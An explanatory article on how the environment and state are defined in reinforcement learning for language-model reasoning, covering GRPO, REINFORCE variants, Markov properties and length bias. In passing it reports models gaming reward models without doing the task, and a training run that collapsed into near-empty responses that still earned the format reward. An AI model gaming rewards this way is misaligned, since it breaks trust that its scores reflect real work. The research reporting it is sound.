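# How the definition of the environment shapes reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models

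## What is the environment when a language model learns to reason from rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that actions leading to reward become more likely. Developers now use it to teach language models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning on a maths or programming problem, a program checks the final answer, and training updates the model's parameters to make the text that led to correct answers more likely.

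All reinforcement learning has an environment, which determines what the system sees at each step and how its actions change what it sees next. The environment is easy to identify for a robot or a board game. When a language model works alone on an algebra problem, the environment is so simple that papers often leave it out, as Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Markovian Thinker*. But it still determines what text the model sees each time it picks the next word.

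### How a model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). Given some text, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Generation is autoregressive, meaning the software samples one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, counting both the prompt and its own output. The model works only from the text in that window and what training has stored in its parameters.

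Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a hard question is often a quick wrong answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) recounts that researchers first got this behaviour by changing the prompt, for instance by adding "Let us think step by step", with no further training. The steps help partly because the model can use the intermediate results it has already written when it writes the next line.

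### One problem from prompt to reward

A language model might be asked for the last digit of 7 to the power 100, with an instruction to reason first and then put the final answer in a box. It might write that the last digits of successive powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, that 100 is a multiple of 4, and that the answer is therefore 1. A short program compares the boxed answer with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The program does not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument.

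In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checking function scores the model's output. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training methods for open models. The usual practice before it was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores the output. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a checking function. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the function compared the final number in the model's response with the known answer and gave 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise. Rewards of 1 and 0 are more common, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

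*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. It used fixed rules to score the output, comparing maths answers with the correct ones and running code against test cases, and gave a separate reward for following the format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models learn to get high scores from them without doing the task. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

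### The parts of the decision problem

The standard formal description of such a setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a transition rule, rewards and a distribution over starting states. The policy is the rule that picks actions, and the environment is everything else. For a model that writes one token at a time, the parts are as follows.

| Part | General meaning | Token-by-token generation |
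|---|---|---|
| State $s_t$ | What the policy reads at step $t$ | The prompt plus every token so far |
| Action $a_t$ | What the policy picks | The next token |
| Policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ | A probability for each action in each state | The language model, with parameters $\theta$ |
| Transition rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ | How a state and an action yield the next state | Append the token to the state |
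| Reward | A number after each action | 0 until the end, then 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if not |
| Start | Where an episode begins | A prompt from the training set |
| End | Where an episode stops | An end-of-text token, or the token limit |

In symbols, if $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ are the tokens the model writes, then

$$s_t = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

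When a model works alone, all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling, and the transition itself is deterministic. If the model writes "9", the next state is always the old state with "9" added to the end. This is unusual, since a robot that pushes a cup cannot be sure where the cup will end up. Ke and colleagues point out that once the model can call a calculator or a search engine, the next state also depends on the tool.

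An environment with this transition rule is append-only, since tokens enter the state and never leave it. Some papers call it LongCoT, for "long chain of thought". *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example where this matters. R1-Zero is solving an equation with one square root nested inside another. It squares both sides, rearranges, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the original equation. The first attempt, including the polynomial, stays in the state, so the model conditions on it when generating every token of the second.

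The state also gets long. With a prompt of 30 tokens, the model picks its ten-thousandth token based on the 10,029 before it. This hardly mattered in early 2024, when *DeepSeekMath*, an earlier DeepSeek paper, capped each answer in its experiments at 1,024 tokens. A year later, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a cap of 32,768 tokens and doubled it to 65,536 late in the run. The transition rule was the same in both, but for models built on attention, computation grows faster than the length of the text.

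The standard requirement in reinforcement learning is that a state should summarise the past and retain all "essential" information, as Sutton and Barto put it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's main textbook. More precisely, the state should have the Markov property, which means that once the current state and action are known, earlier states and actions give no further information about what comes next. An append-only state automatically has this property because it contains the whole past, but that leaves open whether the property is useful in this case.

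This formulation predates reasoning models. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper about replacing human preference labels with labels from a model, defines the state as the input and all text generated so far, with a single reward after the final token. RLVR changed only the source of the reward.

### From a reward to an update

The reward arrives as a single number after perhaps thousands of tokens, and training has to convert it into a change in the model's parameters. Let $\tau$ stand for a whole episode, $s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T$, and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. The aim is to raise the average reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. The probability of an episode is a product of the starting probability, the policy's choices and the transitions:

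$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The gradient of $J$, meaning the direction in parameter space in which average reward rises fastest, is $\sum_\tau R(\tau) \nabla p_\theta(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, this equals $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau) \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)]$, an average that sampling can estimate. The logarithm turns the products into sums, and of the three kinds of term only the policy's depends on $\theta$. The others have zero gradient, which leaves

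$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].$$

This is the basic policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the algorithm that estimates it from samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the full derivation. In practice, the model writes some answers, the checker scores them, and the update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers, given the state in which the model wrote it.

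With rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient estimate is right on average but very noisy, and wrong answers contribute nothing to it. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline from the reward and weight each answer by the difference. This difference estimates the advantage, which is how much better an outcome was than the average for the same prompt. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero.

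Older methods trained a second large network to predict that average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and *DeepSeek-R1* used, measures it instead. The model answers the same prompt $G$ times, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model attempts the last-digit problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Some code divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, notes that the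 estimate depends on this convention. Rewards of 10 and 0 would give the same advantages, since the standard deviation grows along with the rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight in training. If only one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, whereas if four are correct, each gets +1.00. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an ongoing disagreement about this division. It gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and some researchers drop it because they consider this a bias. But those prompts include the hardest problems, where a single success may be the most useful example in the batch. When all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero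 in these cases.

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If one of the two correct attempts contained a false start, those tokens also get +1.73. *DeepSeekMath* also averages over the tokens within each answer, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than one in a short wrong answer. *OR Else* reports that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects GRPO's bias toward longer responses. In an append-only environment, a longer response also makes the state larger.

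Clipping keeps the updates small. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the direction its advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the gradient (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Many implementations also penalise drift from the starting model, though researchers often omit this penalty when training models to reason.

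### The rule that drops out

The transition rule $P$ dropped out of the derivation because it does not contain $\theta$. This probably helps explain why people seldom mention the rule, since a programmer can write the whole training loop without naming it. But the final formula still includes $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which depends on the state $s_t$, and $P$ produced that state. Changing $P$ would leave the gradient formula the same, but the model would learn to choose tokens from different inputs.

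Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, compare two rules for updating the state in puzzles such as Sudoku, where an action is a move like "put 7 in row 2, column 5". Under the append rule, the state after thirty moves is the starting grid followed by a list of thirty moves, and the model has to work out from the list which cells are now full. Under the other rule, the environment writes the 7 into the grid and passes on only the new grid, so the state stays the same size after every move. The goal of the puzzle is the same under both rules, and the same learning algorithm can train a model on either version.

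The append rule is a choice. Yang and colleagues call the standard set-up "a reasonable default, not a constraint", which seems fair because it needs no knowledge of the task, discards nothing, and produced the results in *DeepSeek-R1*. For ordinary mathematics, Aghajohari and colleagues instead have the environment delete most of the earlier reasoning at regular intervals. This is harder than in Sudoku, where the rules of the puzzle make the current grid a sufficient state. A long proof has no equivalent of the grid, so any rule that discards part of the proof must either fix in advance which text to keep or leave the model to learn what to write down before the rest is deleted.

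## Is token-by-token generation Markov, and does that help?

The append-only environment gets the Markov property by keeping the whole past in the state, and the same trick works for any process at all. Suppose someone deals cards from a shuffled deck without putting them back. If the state is only the last card dealt, the property fails, since the chance of another king depends on how many kings came earlier. If the state is the list of all cards dealt so far, the property holds, because the current state already contains every earlier one. In symbols, $s_t$ fixes $s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}$, so

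$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

however the process works. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses this construction for language. Calling the result a Markov decision process is correct, but it says nothing about language or reasoning.

The list of cards also contains more information than necessary. The order of the cards doesn't affect what comes next, so the unordered hand would be enough. Five cards can arrive in 311,875,200 orders but make only 2,598,960 hands, with 120 orders for each. Someone estimating what follows a given hand can pool observations from all 120 orders instead of making a separate estimate for each.

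### A tree whose branches never rejoin

*Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) calls a process history-injective when exactly one history leads to each state. The reachable states then form a tree. For a language model, the root is the prompt, each possible next token starts a branch, and no two branches meet, because identical strings have the same token at every position. By contrast, many different movements can bring a robot arm's joints to the same position. Text generation remains history-injective even when there is randomness. If a search tool returns an unpredictable result, the result is added to the context, which still has only one history.

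For example, to solve $3x + 5 = x + 11$, a model might subtract 5 from both sides and write $3x = x + 6$, then subtract $x$ and write $2x = 6$. Or it might subtract $x$ first and write $2x + 5 = 11$, then subtract 5 and write $2x = 6$. Either way, only the division remains. But the middle lines differ, so the append-only environment has two different states, which stay separate through $x = 3$.

This matters when estimating values. The value of a state is the average reward that follows it, and the simplest way to store values is a table with one row per state. Suppose a weak model makes four attempts to finish from each derivation and succeeds three times after the first and once after the other. The table holds 0.75 and 0.25, and neither row affects the other. Merging the rows gives an estimate of 0.5 from eight attempts, with a standard error of about 0.18 instead of the 0.25 that four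 attempts would give. Real attempts also vary in wording, so most long texts occur only once in training, and most rows would hold the outcome of a single attempt.

Merging the two derivations needs some care because their values under the current model may differ. The model is conditioned on different text after each one and may continue differently. The best achievable value is the same after both, ignoring any difference in the tokens left.

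In a board game, many move sequences can lead to the same position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect-4 with seven columns in which play continues until the board is full, so only the number of disks in each column matters. On a board with at least ten rows, ten moves allow about 282 million sequences but only 8,008 sets of column heights. With $|A|$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of histories grows as $|A|^H$, and Yuan and Xie base their theoretical case for compact task states on this growth.

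Treating a graph with merging paths as a tree can also give wrong answers. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), Bengio, Jain and colleagues wanted to build molecules piece by piece and sample each one in proportion to its reward. They proved that a method that assumes a tree samples each molecule in proportion to its reward times the number of ways to build it. If two molecules have the same reward, but one can be built in six orders and the other in only one, the method samples the first six times as often.

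### What a neural network has to learn

A neural network computes its output from the text rather than looking it up in a table, so training on one derivation can change what it does after another. In the algebra example, both texts end with "2x = 6", and a network that relies mostly on the last line will treat them alike. Connect-4 is harder because a list of moves doesn't show the board. In both cases, the network has to learn from data which differences to ignore. Yuan and Xie point out that an unfamiliar sequence of moves can therefore lead to a mistake even when the resulting board is familiar.

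Vafa and colleagues tested whether transformers learn this. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, then took two routes to the same intersection with the same destination and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. Nearly 100% of the models' top predictions were legal turns, but the model trained on random walks passed the test for only half of the states, and those trained on shortest and near-shortest routes passed for only 10% and 5%. The failure had practical effects when the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with a random legal one. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to under 10%, while the random-walk model's barely changed.

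The same gap appeared in language models that had not been trained on the task. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but scored 0.21 on recognizing when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open. These models are old, and current ones may do much better. Good next-step predictions are probably still weak evidence that a model has merged equivalent histories. Training data also matters. A model trained on synthetic Othello games did well on the test, while one trained on championship games did poorly. A plausible reason is that random play reaches the same position in more ways.

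Some training methods merge states directly instead of relying on the network to merge them. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first examined Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method older than GRPO. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate a value at every token. They estimated the true value of about 5,000 partial solutions to maths problems by running 20 continuations from each. The critic's average error on unseen problems was 0.161, hardly better than the 0.164 from using the group's average reward everywhere. Their method Numca keeps a dictionary whose keys are the numbers that have appeared so far, and pools all attempts that share a key. This cut the error to 0.136. On science questions, where numbers are rare, Numca did no better than the group average. It is in effect the table of values from the algebra example, and it works only where the key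 is a reasonable measure of progress.

Agents that act in an outside environment offer better keys for matching states across attempts. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) groups identical environment states across attempts at the same task and compares the actions taken from each. *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also lets values pass between attempts. Suppose one attempt goes from the hall to the kitchen and fails, and another goes from the garage to the kitchen and succeeds. Scoring each visit by its own ending gives the hall 0 and the garage 1. If the two kitchens are the same state, the kitchen has a value of 0.5, and so do the hall and the garage, ignoring the discount for later rewards. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, this method beat the strongest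 alternative by 5.59 percentage points with a small model. The policy still reads its full language context, and only the credit calculation uses the merged states.

The tree does have one mathematical advantage. Generating answers is expensive, so developers often update a model several times on the same batch. After the first update, the batch comes from an outdated policy, and an exact correction needs to compare how likely the new and old policies are to reach each state. Where histories merge, that probability is a sum over every route. In a tree there is only one route, so Siboni obtains the ratio exactly for each sampled text:

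$$\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s_t)}{d_{\text{old}}(s_t)} = \prod_{i<t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

PPO and GRPO leave this factor out. Putting it back is difficult because long products are unstable. For example, a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000. In Siboni's experiments on hard scheduling problems, the correction sped up learning when used only for a short warm-up, but had no effect or did harm when it stayed on throughout. This is a modest benefit from a state space where different token sequences never lead to the same state.

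### A finite window makes a finite chain

The tree cannot grow forever because a model's context window is limited. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The states are all the texts of up to $K$ tokens, roughly $T^K$ of them. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) calls the same thing a $K$-order chain, meaning that the next token depends only on the last $K$.

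With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 01 the chain moves to 010 or 011, as in the append-only environment. At 011 the window is full, so the model drops the oldest token and the next state is 110 or 111, the same two states that can follow 111. Histories now merge, but only because the tokens on which they differ are old enough to have been dropped. The prompt is the oldest text, so it is dropped first. Zekri and colleagues prove that if the chain runs long enough, the probabilities of its states settle to values that do not depend on the prompt, which is useless behaviour for a system meant to solve the problem in the prompt.

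Reasoning runs normally stop before this happens because developers set the token limit to fit the window, so the runs stay in the part of the chain where texts only get longer. The chain being finite also helps little at the scale of real models, since GPT-3's chain has about $10^{9632}$ possible transitions.

### Three meanings of "Markov"

Papers on this subject use "Markov" for three different properties, and a state can have one without the others.

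The equation at the start of this section states the formal Markov property. When Aghajohari and colleagues call a model a "Markovian Thinker", they mean that it reads a state of constant size however long it reasons. Yuan and Xie want a compact task state that holds everything that matters for future decisions and nothing else, and in their puzzle experiments it worked much better than a list of moves.

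| State | Formal property | Constant size | Compact task state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt plus every token so far | Yes | No | No |
| Last card dealt | No | Yes | No |
| Prompt plus the last part of the reasoning | Yes, apart from hidden limits | Yes | Only if that part holds what matters |
| Current Sudoku grid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Assuming that a state is Markov because it is compact causes the most trouble. Yuan and Xie require that any two histories with the same compact state lead to the same probabilities for later states and rewards, which shortening a text does not guarantee. If a household agent's summary leaves out which drawers it has searched, two different situations can have the same summary, and the best next action may differ between them.

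Pure mathematics is a little different because the prompt still determines the correct answer after the environment deletes some reasoning. The next context still depends only on the current one, so the Markov property holds. But the model can lose work, such as a lemma that took 3,000 tokens to prove, and it may fail because it has no budget left to prove the lemma again.

### When the text leaves something out

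Even an append-only text can lack part of the real state, and the simplest example is the time left before a deadline. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two places, A and B. An agent starts in A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. With five steps, the best plan is to wait four times and then jump, for a total reward of 1. An agent that cannot see the time cannot tell one step in A from another. If it always acts the same way there, it either jumps at once and ends with 1 − 4 = −3, or never jumps and gets 0.

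The remaining time is therefore part of the state, though Pardo and colleagues note that elapsed time is enough when the limit never changes. The length of an append-only text shows the elapsed time, so a network can in principle learn a fixed token limit. A changing limit is harder to learn. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a cutoff and tightens the cutoff between rounds of training, so a 5,000-token draft may have room to continue in one round and none in the next. DeepSeek also doubled the cap while training R1-Zero, which changed how many tokens remained at a given length. Another method, LCPO, writes the target budget into the prompt, where the model can read it.

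Deleting earlier text can leave the model unable to tell how much of its budget remains. Aghajohari and colleagues cap the number of chunks, but their environment does not write the count into the prompt after a reset. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, half of each carried over, and a total budget of 24,000, there are at most five chunks. A prompt at the start of the third chunk can look just like one at the start of the fifth, even though the model could still check its work in the third and should answer soon in the fifth. Adding a line with the number of chunks left would fix this with few extra tokens.

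Pardo and colleagues distinguish deadlines that belong to the task from those that exist only to make training convenient. An unfinished answer is a failure if users will face the same token limit. But if the limit is there only to save computation, giving that answer a reward of zero penalises reasoning that might have reached the right answer a few hundred tokens later. In that case they replace the missing reward with the estimated value of the last state, but GRPO has no critic to supply that estimate.

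When a model uses tools, the text, however long, does not capture the full state of the world. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) models a tool-using agent as a partially observable process, in which the true state includes information such as database contents and user preferences, but the agent sees only messages and tool outputs. Two booking agents may have identical transcripts while the last seat is still free in one case and already sold in the other, so the same request will get different replies.

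The usual fix is to treat the whole interaction history as the state again. This restores the Markov property, since the history contains all the evidence the agent has for estimating the hidden conditions, but it does not reveal whether the seat is free. The append rule is also better justified here than in algebra, where a model can derive $2x = 6$ again from the original equation. If the environment deletes a message stating a customer's preference, the agent has to ask again, because it cannot work out the preference by reasoning for longer.

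## Is this a sequence of decisions or one decision?

When a language model solves an algebra problem without tools, the only text added to its context after the prompt is its own. The whole answer can therefore be described as a single choice made after reading the prompt. In reinforcement learning, this kind of problem is called a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context, picks one action and gets a reward, and the episode ends. For example, a website might use a visitor's details to choose one of five adverts, then record whether the visitor clicks. Each episode has only one action, so nobody has to work out which of several actions earned the reward.

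*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025) argues that the usual way of training reasoning models is a contextual bandit presented as an MDP. It points to two assumptions in this setup. First, the state contains only the prompt and the model's own past actions, so the environment adds no new information. Second, training spreads one final reward evenly over all the tokens, regardless of which ones helped. On this view, the model chooses one response from all possible responses, and writing token by token is only how it assembles that response.

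### One gradient with two descriptions

As in the derivation of the policy gradient, the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. Multiplying the gradient by a single advantage $A$ gives

$$A \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

When every token in an answer has the same advantage, the token-by-token update is the same vector as the update for a bandit whose only action is the whole answer. Training therefore doesn't depend on which description the programmer has in mind.

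The identity fails if different tokens have different advantages, because $A$ no longer factors out of the sum. It also fails after the first of several updates on the same batch. A bandit method would then correct for the change in policy with one probability ratio for the whole answer, while GRPO computes and clips a separate ratio for each token. If an unpredictable tool result arrives in the middle of the answer, the answer can't be described as one choice at all, because the model picks its later tokens after seeing the result.

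However, giving tokens different advantages does not necessarily change the training objective. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) shows that a baseline can depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens without changing the average gradient. Whole-answer credit and correctly estimated token-level credit therefore have the same average gradient but differ in how noisy their estimates are. In practice, finer credit is worthwhile only if it removes enough noise to justify the extra computation.

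The bandit argument also applies to much more than text. Any problem with a known start, deterministic transitions and one final reward is formally a choice among complete sequences of actions. This includes mazes, and Sudoku when the state is the current grid. It even includes an environment that deletes old reasoning by a fixed rule, though training must then also credit the text that survives each deletion. But some positions in a maze are closer to the exit than others, and a learner can use that. In an append-only environment, different histories never lead to the same state, but some partial answers are still more promising than others. GRPO ignores these differences by design, though another algorithm could use them in the same environment.

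### The earlier case from human feedback

Before reasoning models became common, *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) made the case for treating the response as one action. It argued that only complete responses get a meaningful score in RLHF, so there is little point in modelling partial ones. It also argued that the usual worry about noisy gradients is exaggerated for language models, because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step and so explores far fewer actions than its vocabulary allows.

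Their preferred method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples several responses to a prompt and computes each one's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the others. If two of eight responses are correct, and correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each correct response has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, about +0.86, and each wrong one has 0 − 2/7, about −0.29. Up to a constant factor, this is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation.

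GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with reference texts, in place of human judges. On summarisation, RLOO's outputs won 77.9% of the comparisons and PPO's won 67.6%. On a dialogue dataset with Llama-7B, the figures were 64.1% and 32.0%. RLOO and PPO differ in several ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of treating a whole response as one action. A closer test compares plain REINFORCE, which scores the whole response, with a policy gradient that uses a learned baseline for every partial response. REINFORCE did better by 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points in the three settings, so modelling partial responses brought no benefit.

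This evidence is hard to apply to long reasoning. In the Llama dialogue experiment, average response length ranged from 16 to 104 tokens, depending on the method. Sharing one reward among 60 tokens is a much milder problem than sharing it among 30,000.

### From GRPO to supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example texts. In the filtered iterative version, the model writes its own examples, a checker sorts them into correct and wrong, and the model trains on them. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. Samineni and colleagues derive this method from GRPO. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the new probability of token $t$ in answer $i$ divided by its old probability, and let $L_i$ be the length of that answer.

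They first drop the KL term, which penalises drift from the starting model, on the grounds that clipping already limits drift. They then assume that every ratio lies inside the clip range, so that clipping does nothing. This leaves

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \frac{\rho_{i,t} A_{i,t}}{L_i}.$$

GRPO gives all tokens in an answer the same advantage, so $A_{i,t}$ becomes $A_i$ and moves outside the inner sum. Finally, a binary reward means that all correct answers to a prompt share one positive advantage $A^+$, and all wrong ones share one negative advantage $A^-$:

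$$\frac{1}{G} \left[ \sum_{i \in \text{correct}} \frac{A^+}{L_i} \sum_{t} \rho_{i,t} \; + \sum_{i \in \text{wrong}} \frac{A^-}{L_i} \sum_{t} \rho_{i,t} \right].$$

Following the gradient of this expression raises the probability of tokens in correct answers and lowers it for tokens in wrong ones.

The method they tested also departs from GRPO by replacing $A^+$ and $A^-$ with fixed weights of 0.5 in each direction. They sampled five answers per prompt. If one of the five is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of +2 and each wrong answer −0.5, so the positive and negative weights balance. If the fixed weight applies to each answer, the four wrong answers together outweigh the correct one by four to one.

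The word "supervised" is also debatable here, because weights of +0.5 and −0.5 are exactly what REINFORCE gives with rewards of 1 and 0 and a constant baseline of 0.5. Similarly, *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) shows that training only on correct answers is REINFORCE with no baseline. Because the supervised and reinforcement learning descriptions are equivalent, the derivation can't show which name is right. It is more useful for showing that GRPO has no term for where in an answer the model went wrong.

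The assumption about clipping matters more than it seems to. In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model without a KL penalty. Only about 1% of the ratios hit the clip limits, yet training went very differently with and without clipping. A plain policy gradient without clipping eventually produced near-empty responses that earned the reward for correct formatting. Ordinary GRPO collapsed too, which they attribute to clipping that leaves large ratios unchecked when the advantage is negative. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that removing clipping did no harm in RLHF, so its effect seems to depend on the setting. Samineni and colleagues restored the ratios and clipping for their experiments, and discarded prompts whose answers were all correct or all wrong. Their version of fine-tuning therefore closely resembles GRPO, but with different weights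 and no KL term.

### How close are the scores?

The experiments used GSM8K and Countdown, a game in which the model combines three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The table gives accuracy after training, in percent.

| Model and test | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct and wrong answers | Fine-tuning on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.87 | 55.72 | 51.71 |
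| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.73 | 37.86 | 44.01 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.24 | 76.37 | 74.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.43 | 65.89 | 53.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 84.59 | 83.54 | 81.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown | 55.96 | 54.91 | 56.92 |
| DeepSeek-math-7B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 83.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 91.5 | not tested |

On GSM8K, GRPO and fine-tuning on both kinds of answer have similar scores at every model size. The 1.5B model's gap is 1.9 points, but the test has only about 1,300 questions, so the standard error is about 1.6 points, not counting differences between training runs. On Countdown, the same model's gap is 5.5 points with a standard error of about 2.1, which is harder to attribute to chance.

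GSM8K is a weak test of the claim, though, because almost any training works on it. Fine-tuning the 1.5B model only to make wrong answers less likely gave 76.04% on GSM8K and zero on Countdown. DeepSeek-math-7B started at 0.07% on GSM8K. A model already tuned for mathematics could hardly be that bad at school arithmetic, so much of its gain probably came from learning the answer format.

The largest difference appeared when models trained on GSM8K were tested on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. Llama-3.2-3B scored 40.8% before training, 34.0% after GRPO and 49.4% after fine-tuning on both kinds of answer. Samineni and colleagues call the fine-tuned model's result "slightly higher", but a 15-point gap on 500 questions is large. It favours their fine-tuning method but is evidence against their claim that fine-tuning and GRPO are equivalent.

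### Why do the answers get longer?

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, which DeepSeek took as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the way GRPO distributes the reward, which divides each answer's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token gets −0.0058 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one. Training therefore penalises each token in the short answer ten times as much, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

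The overall effect on response length depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set, where most answers are wrong, pushes the model towards longer responses until it can solve most of the questions.

Samineni and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown during training. Under GRPO, wrong answers became rarer but much longer, while correct ones lengthened only slightly. Fine-tuning on both kinds of answer had the same effect. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone also made wrong answers rarer, but not longer. Selection could explain some of the growth under GRPO, since the problems still unsolved late in training are the hard ones, but it would probably have lengthened wrong answers in the correct-only run too.

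Dividing by the answer's length causes this bias, although they trace it to the way the field defines the MDP. In the bandit description, the update applies to the whole answer, and the weight on $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is $A/L$ for an answer of length $L$. This weight doesn't depend on intermediate states, so a model that produced the entire answer at once would have the same bias. A programmer can remove the division without changing the environment.

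Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this with Dr. GRPO, which keeps the append-only state and the single advantage for each answer but removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward's increase had slowed, while Dr. GRPO's levelled off, and its wrong answers on the test sets were much shorter. Because the experiment removed both divisions together, it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length, though that is the division whose formula predicts the result. Responses also got longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so the bias explains only part of the growth.

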